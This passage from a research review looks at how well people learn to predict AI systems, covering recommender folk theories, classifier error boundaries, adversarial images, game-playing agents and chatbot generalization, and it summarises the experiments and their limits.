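In contrast, seeing the two feeds side by side changed people's minds in one session. Two to six months later, 21 of the 30 participants who replied to a follow-up said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by changing their settings or being choosier about what they liked. The comparison had given them evidence that their old theory could not explain, and ordinary use rarely provides such evidence.

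People can know that a filter exists without knowing how it chooses. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, published by the same group in 2016, describes ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. The news site Quartz listed all ten in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

| Folk theory | What people believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see |
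| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a photo or video |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you |
| Original content | Your own photo spreads further than one you share from another page |
| Control panel | Hiding posts and changing settings shapes your feed |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly crowd out the rest |
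| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some posts by chance |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook perceives everything about you, and nobody can know how |

Nobody outside Facebook could check how accurate these theories were, because the company did not say exactly how the feed worked. Most of them concern a detail, such as whether photos count against a post, and several could be true at once. The last two are almost no help in predicting which post will come next. When asked how they would change their own feeds, participants drew only on the personal engagement and control panel theories, and eight could not think of a way to do it.

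A false theory of how a device works can still be useful. Quartz cites a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of people who treated a thermostat like a tap, as if turning it further made more heat flow. In some cases, they used less energy than people with a more accurate theory.

### Beliefs and real systems in 2025 and 2026

More recently, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025, *Impressively Scary*) extracted image-recognition models from the Instagram and TikTok apps and showed them to 21 people. These models run on the user's phone, and the researchers could not establish what the companies used them for, so studying them reveals little about how the feeds rank posts. But the researchers could still compare participants' beliefs with a real system.

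Before the demonstration, participants said when they thought Instagram applied AI to a picture: on opening it, while editing it, when using a face filter, or after posting it. Ten people chose all four. Only one of the other 11 chose opening the picture, which is when the extracted model ran. The model analyzed a photo as soon as the user selected it for a short video, even if they never posted it. TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was open. The other choices may not have been wrong, since Instagram could use different models at other times. But not choosing "on opening it" fits participants' broader belief that apps analyze what people deliberately give them, such as posts and likes. One participant reasoned that Instagram wouldn't receive a photo until it was posted.

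In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which many users think is useless. They had automated accounts watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's history into several identical accounts and made the copies behave differently. Pressing the button reduced the number of videos on the topic, usually by more than skipping them did. But when accounts started watching such videos again, many of their feeds filled back up with them, especially for cooking and fitness.

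The belief that the button does nothing is therefore false, but it may match the experience of someone who presses it and later watches a cooking video to the end. Such a user might first think that the button works and later that it doesn't, while assuming throughout that it is a switch that should stay off. The audit suggests that the button is one signal among many, which later behavior can outweigh. Kaplan and colleagues did not interview users, so it is unknown how many think of the button as a switch.

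Users could find out what YouTube's "Not interested" button does by trying it, but few seem to experiment. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the button was meant to affect recommendations. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave 15 people a tool for steering their YouTube Shorts feeds over ten days. Those who received prompts while they browsed refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative.

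A correct belief about a feed can go out of date. X published its recommender's code in 2023 and again in January 2026. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), both versions score a post by adding weighted predictions of how the user will react to it, but the weight for replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in the figures that X published in August 2026. A 2% predicted chance of a reply used to add 0.27 to a post's score and now adds 0.10. A user who had worked out how strongly replies counted would now be wrong about that, though still right that X adds up predicted reactions.

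## How many trials does it take to learn where a classifier goes wrong?

Users of a recommender or an office display rarely find out whether they have understood it correctly, but experiments with classifiers can give people feedback after every trial. With this feedback, people can learn a simple, consistent pattern of errors in fewer than 75 trials. They do much worse when the errors are partly random, and in one experiment with a real image classifier, people learned little from 60 trials.

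People have to learn the classifier's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a program that predicts whether a patient will soon be back in the hospital. If the program is wrong only about young patients with low blood pressure, a doctor has one kind of patient to remember. If it also fails on older patients with high blood pressure, the doctor has two kinds to remember, and neither age nor blood pressure is a warning sign by itself.

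The errors may also be partly random. If the program is wrong about 90% of young patients with low blood pressure, a doctor who knows the pattern perfectly will still overrule some correct predictions. Errors can look random even when they have a cause, because the program may use information that the doctor can't see.

### A game about an unreliable assistant

Bansal and colleagues built an online assembly-line game to study how people learn an AI's error boundary without their skill at the task affecting the results. In each round, an object such as a small red circle appears, and an AI called Marvin labels it defective or not defective. The player can accept the label or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16.

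Players could not learn to recognize defective objects, because the game generated the true labels at random. But Marvin's errors followed a rule. It might be wrong about every small circle, for example. If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong about a certain kind of object, accepting its label earns on average

4 × (1 − p) − 16 × p = 4 − 20p cents

This is positive only when p is below 20%. The game records whether players rely on Marvin, not what they predict, but the payoffs link the two closely because players make money only by accepting labels when Marvin is likely to be right.

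The researchers traced the choices of one player who could see three features of each object. For this player, Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to distrust it on those too, the player made a mistake on another small red circle, and only then worked out that color was irrelevant. Most of the player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

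That is slower than logically necessary. If each of the three features has two possible values, there are 12 rules that combine two conditions, such as "small and red" or "small and circular". If Marvin fails on a small red circle, only three of them remain possible. If he then gets a small red square and a large red circle right, only "small and circular" remains. A player who knew that the rule had exactly two conditions could find it from one failure and two successes. Real players didn't know what form the rule took, and had to remember earlier rounds while playing new ones.

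Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (red squares and small circles, say) than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when objects had more visible features. With n two-valued features there are 2n(n − 1) possible two-condition rules, so going from three features to five raises the number from 12 to 40. Adding a condition to a single rule raised scores, which the researchers attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

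### Learning curves with and without random errors

The researchers also varied how reliably Marvin followed its rule. The table lists the four versions and their average payoffs, calculated from the formula above.

| Error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Average payoff for accepting an object that fits | Average payoff for accepting another object | Share of players choosing the best action |
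|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rises toward 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rises toward 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rises toward 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stays near 50% |

Players kept improving when Marvin made errors only on objects that fit the rule, but they hardly improved when it also made occasional errors on other objects. Those other errors are misleading because a player who takes them seriously will look for a pattern that doesn't exist.

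The flat curve may understate what these players knew. Accepting a label for an object outside the rule earned them only a cent on average and carried a 15% chance of losing 16 cents. Someone who understood Marvin perfectly might still have pressed "compute" to avoid the risk. Even a player who knew the rule perfectly could have predicted Marvin's success only 85% of the time.

The rising curves probably overstate how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove those who were clicking carelessly. But people who tried hard and never found the rule would also have scored low. The curves therefore show how the more successful players learned, and the share of all players who would reach the same level is probably lower.

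### When an update moves the boundary

A user who has learned an error boundary can lose the benefit when the developer changes the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor who, after a year of working with a program that is 95% accurate, has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

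For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are elderly. The old version made 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the new version makes 20, all on elderly patients. A doctor who accepts the predictions for elderly patients and checks all the others would have let no errors through before the update. Afterward, the same doctor would let through 20, or one for every five elderly patients.

Players worked with Marvin for 150 rounds of a game. For the first 75, Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label would have earned nothing on average. Players learned which objects Marvin got wrong, and their scores leveled off before the halfway point. Then an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For other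 players, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labeled correctly.

The compatible update raised players' scores. After the incompatible one, players earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn where it went wrong and lost 16 cents for each error they didn't expect. Their scores eventually stabilized again. How much an update hurts users therefore depends partly on how soon the next one comes. If a developer changes a system every few weeks, occasional users may never catch up.

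Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as

(inputs that both versions get right) / (inputs that the old version got right)

They calculated this for programs that predict reoffending, deaths in the hospital and unpaid loans, comparing versions trained on 200 examples with versions trained on 5,000. The new versions were more accurate overall, but their compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may be unusually low. A high score doesn't guarantee safety, because the measure counts new errors without showing where they fall. In the invented example, both versions are right about 930 of the 950 patients the old one was right about, so compatibility is 98%, but the doctor still has trouble because of where the 20 new errors fall.

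Developers can reduce the problem by changing how they train the new version. Training normally minimizes a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The researchers add a second term that counts only the examples the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing almost no accuracy, but increasing compatibility further made the new version noticeably less accurate.

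### Sixty pictures, some of baseball

Unlike Marvin's errors, a real classifier's may not follow a rule that someone could write down in a few words. Bos, Glasgow and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict an image classifier's results and found that their predictions did not improve over several trials. Participants tended to assume that the classifier saw pictures as they did. This is an example of human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI.

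Some of the same researchers tried to help people predict more accurately. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, showed 149 people 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. Half the pictures were related to baseball, and most of the rest showed other sports. Participants predicted whether the classifier would label each picture as baseball, then saw what it had done. In the second and third blocks, some participants also saw the picture's four "neighbors", the images most similar to it by the classifier's own measurements.

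The classifier was right about 14 pictures in each block, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14.

| Average correct predictions (of 20) | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Picture and neighbors (from block 2) | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always expecting the classifier to be right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People who saw only the pictures never reached the baseline. They improved after the first block, but this isn't clear evidence of learning, because everyone saw the same pictures in that block and those may have been harder to predict. The researchers varied the order of the other two blocks, so comparing those is fairer, and the average fell from the second block to the third. One participant wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion."

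A lack of failures can't explain this, because participants saw 18 in 60 trials. The player who learned about small circles had seen only about nine by round 45, if that player's Marvin failed a fifth of the time. The difference probably comes from the error boundary. The baseball classifier described every picture with 4,096 numbers, and its errors may not have shared a feature that people could name. Participants also had to set aside their own immediate and nearly always correct sense of what the picture showed, while Marvin's players had no opinion about which objects were defective.

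The neighbors helped, and by the last block people who saw them were 1.5 pictures ahead of those who didn't, though still barely above the baseline. The benefit may be larger than accuracy alone shows, but Glasgow and colleagues don't report how many errors people caught or how many false alarms they raised.

It is also unclear how much the neighbors taught people about the classifier. Participants did better when more of the neighbors matched the label the classifier would give, so they may have gone with the majority, which works only if someone supplies the neighbors. Seeing neighbors also made people worse at identifying what the pictures really showed. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 93%, while people without neighbors stayed at about 98%. An overseer whose own judgment shifts toward the classifier's labels will find its mistakes harder to notice.

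### First impressions and assumed ability

The failures people see first can affect what they expect later. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 110 students used an AI tool to search cooking videos and check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognized well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognized badly, such as pineapples. Everyone checked the same rules in about 20 minutes, but half started with the tool's strengths and half with its weaknesses.

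Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they trusted the tool too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but later underestimated how well the tool recognized what it was good at. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in each case, and it made no significant difference to how well students judged the tool's weaknesses.

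Neither order taught students to predict the tool's output. In a final test, they saw 12 video frames and said whether the tool would match each one to a given search. They were right about 60% of the time with either order, which Nourani and colleagues describe as barely better than guessing. The order therefore seems to have changed the students' general opinion of the tool without helping them learn where it goes wrong. Because the test came right after the task, it can't show whether the effect wears off. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors did so only temporarily.

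People also have opinions about an AI before they see it do anything. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured these opinions in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, using trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a human or AI partner. For the AI partners, the researchers chose language models, weak by today's standards, whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners.

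Participants who received no feedback thought an AI partner would beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. Other participants learned their partner's actual score after every set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets (48 to 72 questions) and only slowly after that. Their estimates never became fully accurate. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally good human partners.

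To find out what lay behind these estimates, the researchers adapted item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest version,

estimated score = f(perceived ability of the partner − perceived difficulty of the questions for the partner)

where f turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12, with some random noise. The researchers can't observe perceived ability or difficulty directly, but they can infer both from many estimates by many people. They compared this version with one in which the partner has a separate perceived ability for each topic.

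The four-ability version predicted participants' estimates slightly better than the one-ability version, so people noticed that an AI could be stronger on some topics than on others. The four-ability version gave the estimate a participant actually made an average probability (geometric mean) of about 18%, compared with about 16% for the one-ability version and 7.7% for a model that treats all 13 possible scores as equally likely.

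People also expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, much more than they expected this of a person. After the first round of feedback on the less accurate AI partners, participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts for all four topics, including math and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. By the end, their estimates for the topics were still too close together.

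The feedback in this experiment was one score per set of questions, so participants couldn't see which questions the AI got wrong. They could learn how its accuracy differed between topics but not within them. Still, a topic is about the simplest possible error boundary, and participants had four rounds of feedback on each one.

People did not seem to be projecting their own performance onto the AI. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they also expected less of a human partner, but they expected about the same from an AI however well they had done. Trivia may encourage this because people think of computers as good at storing facts. With photographs, people have no such reputation to go on and may rely on what they see.

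### Guessing which mistake a machine will make

People who assume that a classifier labels images as they would will predict it well whenever that assumption is true. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argue that it is true surprisingly often. Adversarial images are designed to make a classifier go wrong. Some are abstract patterns that a neural network labels as a familiar object with high confidence, and others are ordinary photographs with small changes that make the network mislabel them.

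In the first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 abstract patterns and, for each, chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. For example, most people could tell that the network's label for a round golden blob was "bagel" and not "pinwheel". In a harder version with all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants beat chance.

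Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how well they did. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing gets one image right on average, so someone who matches the network on two images counts as beating chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images.

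Dujmović and colleagues calculated average accuracy instead, and ran new experiments. In one, they took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. Some participants chose between the network's label and three random ones. Others chose between labels that all fit the pattern's most obvious feature. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network labeled a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

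| Choice of labels | Chance | Average accuracy | Corrected for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 0.23 |
| All 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Network's label or three random ones | 25% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Network's label or three that also fit | 25% | 28.5% | 0.05 |

People can evidently rule out labels that look nothing like the picture, but can rarely tell which of several plausible labels the network will choose. The last figure somewhat understates people's ability, because the researchers hand-picked tempting alternatives. But the network chose "volcano" from 1,000 labels that included all of the tempting ones. When Dujmović and colleagues generated another type of adversarial image, which looked like television static, participants did no better than chance on any of the images.

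In one of their own experiments, Zhou and Firestone asked participants "What is this?" instead of asking them to think like a machine. Participants chose the network's label 10% of the time, the same rate as when they were asked to predict it. People in the prediction task were probably giving their own answers too, as Poché and colleagues suspect forecasters of text classifiers do. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that some of the changes that mislead networks also influence people, so people's own answers can match the network's for reasons other than chance. But someone who predicts this way has learned nothing about the network and can't anticipate errors they wouldn't make themselves.

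These experiments also tested only part of what an overseer needs. Participants knew that a machine had given each strange pattern a familiar label, and they only had to guess which one. With an altered photograph of a daisy, the harder part is suspecting that the network will label it as anything else.

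## Can people predict what a game-playing agent will do?

A classifier gives one answer per picture, but an agent in a game makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. An observer can try to predict the agent's next move or whether it will win. Many people do this by imagining what they would do in its place. This works fairly well for human players but can fail badly for an AI, even one that plays no better than a person.

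### Will the spaceship land?

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can predict an AI as well as they can predict a human doing the same task. The 119 student participants first played 30 rounds of a video game in which they fired a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. They landed successfully in only 10.5% of rounds on average, and most never did.

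Participants then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator. The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and gradually learns to favor the actions that lead to success. Each recording stopped between 50% and 75% of the way through, and participants guessed whether the landing would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses, but nobody told them after a guess whether it was right. Only some participants knew whether the AI or the human was flying.

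The researchers chose the recordings so that both pilots succeeded 60% of the time. The table shows the results for participants who knew which pilot was flying. The last three rows can be calculated from the first two and the 60% success rate.

| Correct predictions | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| All landings | 58.6% | 68.2% |
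| Balanced accuracy | 58% | 68% |
| Always guessing "success" | 60% | 60% |

Participants correctly predicted just over half of the AI's failures. They predicted success for about 55% of its landings, and someone who did so at random would have predicted only 45% of the failures, so participants had learned something from the recordings, though not much. Guessing "success" every time would have been slightly more accurate overall on the AI's landings, but would have missed every failure. Over 20 landings, the average participant predicted about nine crashes for each pilot. About four of these predictions were right for the AI, and about five for the human.

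Participants did not notice this difference. Their estimates of how many of their predictions had been correct were nearly the same for both pilots, at about 61% in the researchers' statistical model. This was close to the truth for the AI and too low for the human. Participants were therefore not especially overconfident on average, but they wrongly believed the AI was as predictable as the human. Kandul and colleagues worry that supervisors who believe this will see no need for measures to make the AI more predictable.

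Participants who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but about as accurate as the others. Those whose own landing rate was 10 percentage points higher estimated their accuracy about 2 points higher. If this trend held, someone who landed half the time would expect to predict about 70% of landings correctly. Few participants landed nearly that often, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

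### Why an unfamiliar strategy is hard to predict

The two pilots succeeded equally often but flew differently. People usually try to steady the ship above the flags and then bring it down between them. The AI tended to fly outside the flags first and then slide the ship along the ground to the middle. The researchers had trained it only to land as often as possible, not to fly this way. Participants who didn't know who was flying also found the AI harder to predict, so the difficulty probably came from how it flew rather than from people's attitudes to AI.

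Participants predicted success about equally often for both pilots, so the AI's odd approach did not make them predict too many crashes. But they were worse at recognizing both successes and failures for the AI, which suggests that the signs they relied on were less informative about it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a human and an AI each land safely in 60% of attempts, and people predict success whenever the ship looks steady halfway down. The human's ship looks steady in 80% of successful attempts and 30% of failed ones, while the AI's looks steady in 60% of both. Both ships then look steady 60% of the time overall, but the rule correctly predicts the outcome of 76% of the human's attempts and only 52% of the AI's, because looking steady is unrelated to whether the AI lands safely.

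An observer could overcome this by learning which signs matter for the AI, such as its speed as it starts to slide. Kandul's participants had little chance to learn these signs because they got no feedback on their predictions. They had also just spent 30 rounds attempting the landing themselves, which showed them how a human plays. The experiment therefore measures people's first expectations, and the gap might shrink if participants saw how each landing ended.

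Generalizing from these two pilots to AI and people in general is also risky. With 119 participants, there is little doubt that these AI landings were harder to predict than these human ones. But the landings came from only one AI and one human operator, which adding participants would not change. Another person with an eccentric style might be just as hard to predict as this AI, and an AI trained to imitate human landings might be as easy to predict as a human. Testing whether AIs are generally harder to predict than people would require many pilots of each kind.

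Another possible explanation for the gap is that landings ending in a long slide stay undecided for longer. In that case, even someone who understood the AI's strategy perfectly could not have predicted the outcome from the first half. Kandul and colleagues don't report testing this, but researchers could do so by training a computer to predict the outcomes from the same clips. If it did equally well on both pilots, the clips contained the information and people missed it.

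There is more evidence that people can predict human players after a brief look. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched part of one match of an unfamiliar game and predicted a player's moves. Their predictions matched the human players' actual moves about as well as those of the researchers' model of how people approach new games. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, suggest that this may be possible because much everyday behavior follows simple routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their system writes short computer programs to reproduce a player's observed behavior. It predicted human players in a simple grid world about as accurately as other people did. Neither study compared how accurately people predict human and AI players, so they don't confirm the gap in the landing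 experiment.

### Fourteen decisions in a tank game

Kandul's participants only had to predict success or failure. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 students to predict exactly what an agent would do. They analyzed the same experiment at greater length in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). None of the students had taken an AI course or majored in computer science, but 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

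The agent was a tank in the middle of a map with an object in each corner, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city. On each turn it had to attack one of these objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. Whenever it destroyed something, it moved to a new map with whatever health it had left.

After a 20-minute lesson, participants tried to predict 14 of the agent's choices. They had at least eight minutes for each prediction, and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw maps highlighting what had influenced the agent most, a third saw bars showing the agent's estimated points for each possible attack, and a fourth saw both. No group was consistently the most accurate, but accuracy varied greatly between decisions.

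| Decision | Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Only one enemy on the map | Nearly everyone was right |
| 3 | Only one enemy on the map, a tank | At least 75% of the group without explanations were right |
| 2 and 13 | Other easy decisions | At least 75% of the group without explanations were right |
| 4 and 7 | An enemy tank threatened a friend, but the agent attacked another enemy | No group did better than 25% |
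| 10 and 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than 25% |

Random guessing among the four possible targets would be right 25% of the time, but the real baseline was often higher because the agent attacked friends only when it had no alternative. Someone who knew only this and guessed at random among the enemies would be right half the time on a map with two enemies and every time on a map with one. The high scores on decisions 3 and 5 therefore show little more than people's expectation that the agent would attack enemies.

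At decision 4, 77% of participants chose wrongly. Many of them expected the agent to attack the enemy tank, some because the tank was weak and others because it threatened a friend. As one put it, "you need to save your territory first." But the agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it could attack another enemy, probably because the researchers had trained it on six kinds of reward that all concerned forts, towns or cities.

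At decisions 10 and 12, some participants looked for the weakest of several similar forts. The agent's choice at decision 10 may have depended on its own health, which a participant looking only at the targets would miss. After several surprises, one participant gave up on finding a reason and wrote that "this agent is rogue and insane."

Some of the agent's habits came from its training, so people could not work them out from the rules of the game. During training, it sometimes moved at random, a common way for such programs to discover which actions work, and it was penalized when these moves hit friends. The agent learned to expect more of these penalties, even though it stopped moving at random once training ended. Only eight participants noticed that it seemed to fear penalties that would never come. Fifteen noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed.

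Participants' experience with strategy games had little or no relationship to how well they predicted the agent, since being good at such games would not reveal its habits. Landing skill mattered similarly little in Kandul's experiment. AI forecasters can also struggle to predict how a player will behave. *Fig* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems received the rules of an unfamiliar game and the name of the AI model playing it, then estimated how likely the player was to try a certain behavior. The best forecaster was a language model that had seen 16 examples. Three other kinds of forecaster made larger errors on average than simple forecasts based on how common the behavior had been in other games.

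Anderson and colleagues found no sign that participants improved over the 14 decisions, even though participants saw the agent's actual choice each time. However, everyone faced the same decisions, and two of the hardest came near the end. If the later decisions were harder overall, the added difficulty could have hidden some learning. Fourteen examples may also be too few. The player in Bansal's assembly-line game, who had to find a rule with only two conditions, was still making mistakes after 40 rounds.

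### How far off is a wrong guess?

Anderson and colleagues counted every wrong prediction as equally wrong. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) reported the main results of the tic-tac-toe experiment described earlier, which measured how far off each prediction was. The board had 36 squares, and a player needed four in a row to win. A participant's error was the difference between the agent's score for the square it chose and its score for the square the participant had predicted.

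People who used the agent's original display had an average error of 11.3 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for those who used a revised display with more information. The difference may be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

Whether an error of 11 or 12 points is small depends on the board. Early in a game, many squares may have similar scores, so even a random guess could have a small error. Later, one move may win and all the others lose, so a wrong guess could have a large one. The researchers don't report the average error for random guesses among the free squares, so their figures can show which group predicted better but not how well either group understood the agent.

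On move 9 of the first game, 20 of the 34 people with the original display predicted exactly the right square, far more than would be expected from random guesses among the free squares. People did much worse on several decisions in the tank game, even though it had only four options. How hard an agent is to predict evidently depends less on the number of options than on whether its choice makes sense to a person.

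Only eight of the 35 people with the revised display predicted the same move correctly. This display listed the five squares that the agent had scored highest on its previous turn. The opponent had since changed the situation, and the agent chose a square that was not on the list. Ten people based their predictions on the list anyway. They appear to have assumed that the agent's preferences would carry over from one turn to the next, which is reasonable when nothing important has changed. On some other moves the list was still a good guide, and people who had it predicted better than those who didn't.

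Hamid and colleagues also question whether people always need to predict an AI's exact actions. Someone buying a self-driving car may need to know whether it will brake for a pedestrian, but may not care which route it takes. By this standard, the landing task is closer than the two board games to what an overseer needs.

### What players believed about a word-guessing partner

In a cooperative game, players act on their expectations of the agent and find out fairly soon whether those expectations worked. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020), Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues had people play with an AI called WordBot, which gave one-word hints about a secret word while its human partner tried to guess it.

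The researchers first had to analyze WordBot's hints to work out how it behaved, because knowing how they had built it was not enough. For example, WordBot could draw on a database that linked Paris to France, the Eiffel Tower and cafés, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

In the main study, 89 people played five or ten rounds online and then rated statements about WordBot. The researchers compared players who won at least as often as the median player with those who won less often. A higher number in the table means stronger agreement.

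| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Losers | What WordBot actually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints to your guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
| It remembers earlier games | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
| It gives many opposites as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of the time |
| It gives many synonyms as hints | 5.0 | 5.1 | 29% of the time |
| It knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | No, its training data had none |
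| It knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | 35% of its hints were bad |
| It knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | 11% of its hints were bad |

The differences between winners and losers on the first three statements were statistically significant. Losers were more likely to think that WordBot learned from their mistakes and remembered earlier games, as a human partner would. Winners were mostly unsure or doubtful about this, so even they had not clearly understood that WordBot had no memory of earlier games.

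Gero and colleagues conclude that people who won more often had a better idea of WordBot's abilities. But losers gave higher ratings on all seven statements, including the fair statement that WordBot knew about food. Some of them may have been more inclined to agree with any statement. Because most of the statements were flattering, this would look like overestimating WordBot. It is also unclear whether accurate beliefs helped people win. The study didn't test whether players could predict WordBot's next hint.

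Players gave WordBot similar ratings for food and places, although bad hints were about three times as common for places. This fits Kelly's finding that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated. The researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that players saw too few words on each topic to notice a difference. Playing ten rounds instead of five did not significantly change any of the ratings.

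The researchers also had 11 people think aloud while playing, some in pairs, to see how their beliefs changed. The most common kind of remark, 18 out of 100, was about something unexpected. For example, one player was confused to receive both "chill" and "hectic" as hints for the same word. Players often expected hints to be similar in meaning to the secret word and didn't realize that WordBot also gave opposites.

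When surprised in this way, some players felt stupid for not understanding a hint, and defended hints that were clearly no help. Others immediately blamed WordBot and were slow to see that they might have misunderstood. Players often changed their minds when they learned the secret word, because they could then see whether a strange hint had made sense. Participants in the landing experiment never received this kind of ground-truth feedback while making their predictions.

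*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* describes a similar divide in a small preliminary study of a party game. Players had to get a smart speaker to say a certain word without saying it themselves. When this failed, players who blamed their own question tended to learn more about the speaker, such as that it seemed to respond to keywords and not to whole sentences. Those who blamed the speaker kept asking questions that made sense to them. Blaming oneself may help a player learn to get results from an AI, but it is risky for an overseer, as the players who defended WordBot's useless hints showed.

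## Can people tell which questions a chatbot will get right?

Unlike game-playing agents, which do one thing, chatbots answer questions about everything from tax law to dinner recipes. People can try only a tiny share of these questions before deciding what to use a chatbot for, so they judge it by the few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for a person's belief, after seeing how a language model answered one question, about whether it will answer another correctly.

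People generalize about each other in much the same way. Someone who sees a stranger solve a college physics problem will expect the stranger to be able to do basic arithmetic, but will learn little about whether the stranger has read any Japanese literature. This works because people who can do physics can nearly always do arithmetic, but a chatbot's abilities may not be correlated like this.

### How a more capable chatbot can do worse in use

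A benchmark measures a model on a fixed set of questions. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and Vafa and colleagues define performance as

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f)

Here h(x | f) is question x's share of all the questions people give model f, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a more capable model, t is 1 for more questions. But greater capability can also change h, because people who have seen the model do well may trust it with questions it can't answer.

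In the researchers' example, two chatbots both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user works out that the first chatbot is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics.

Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The user asks the first chatbot only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The user asks the second chatbot all 300, and it answers 200 correctly, so its performance in use is only 67%, even though it can answer everything the first one can.

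The second chatbot gave 100 more right answers than the first, along with 100 wrong ones, so switching to it leaves the user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The formula doesn't account for this because it ignores the questions people don't ask the chatbot.

### What one answer tells people about another

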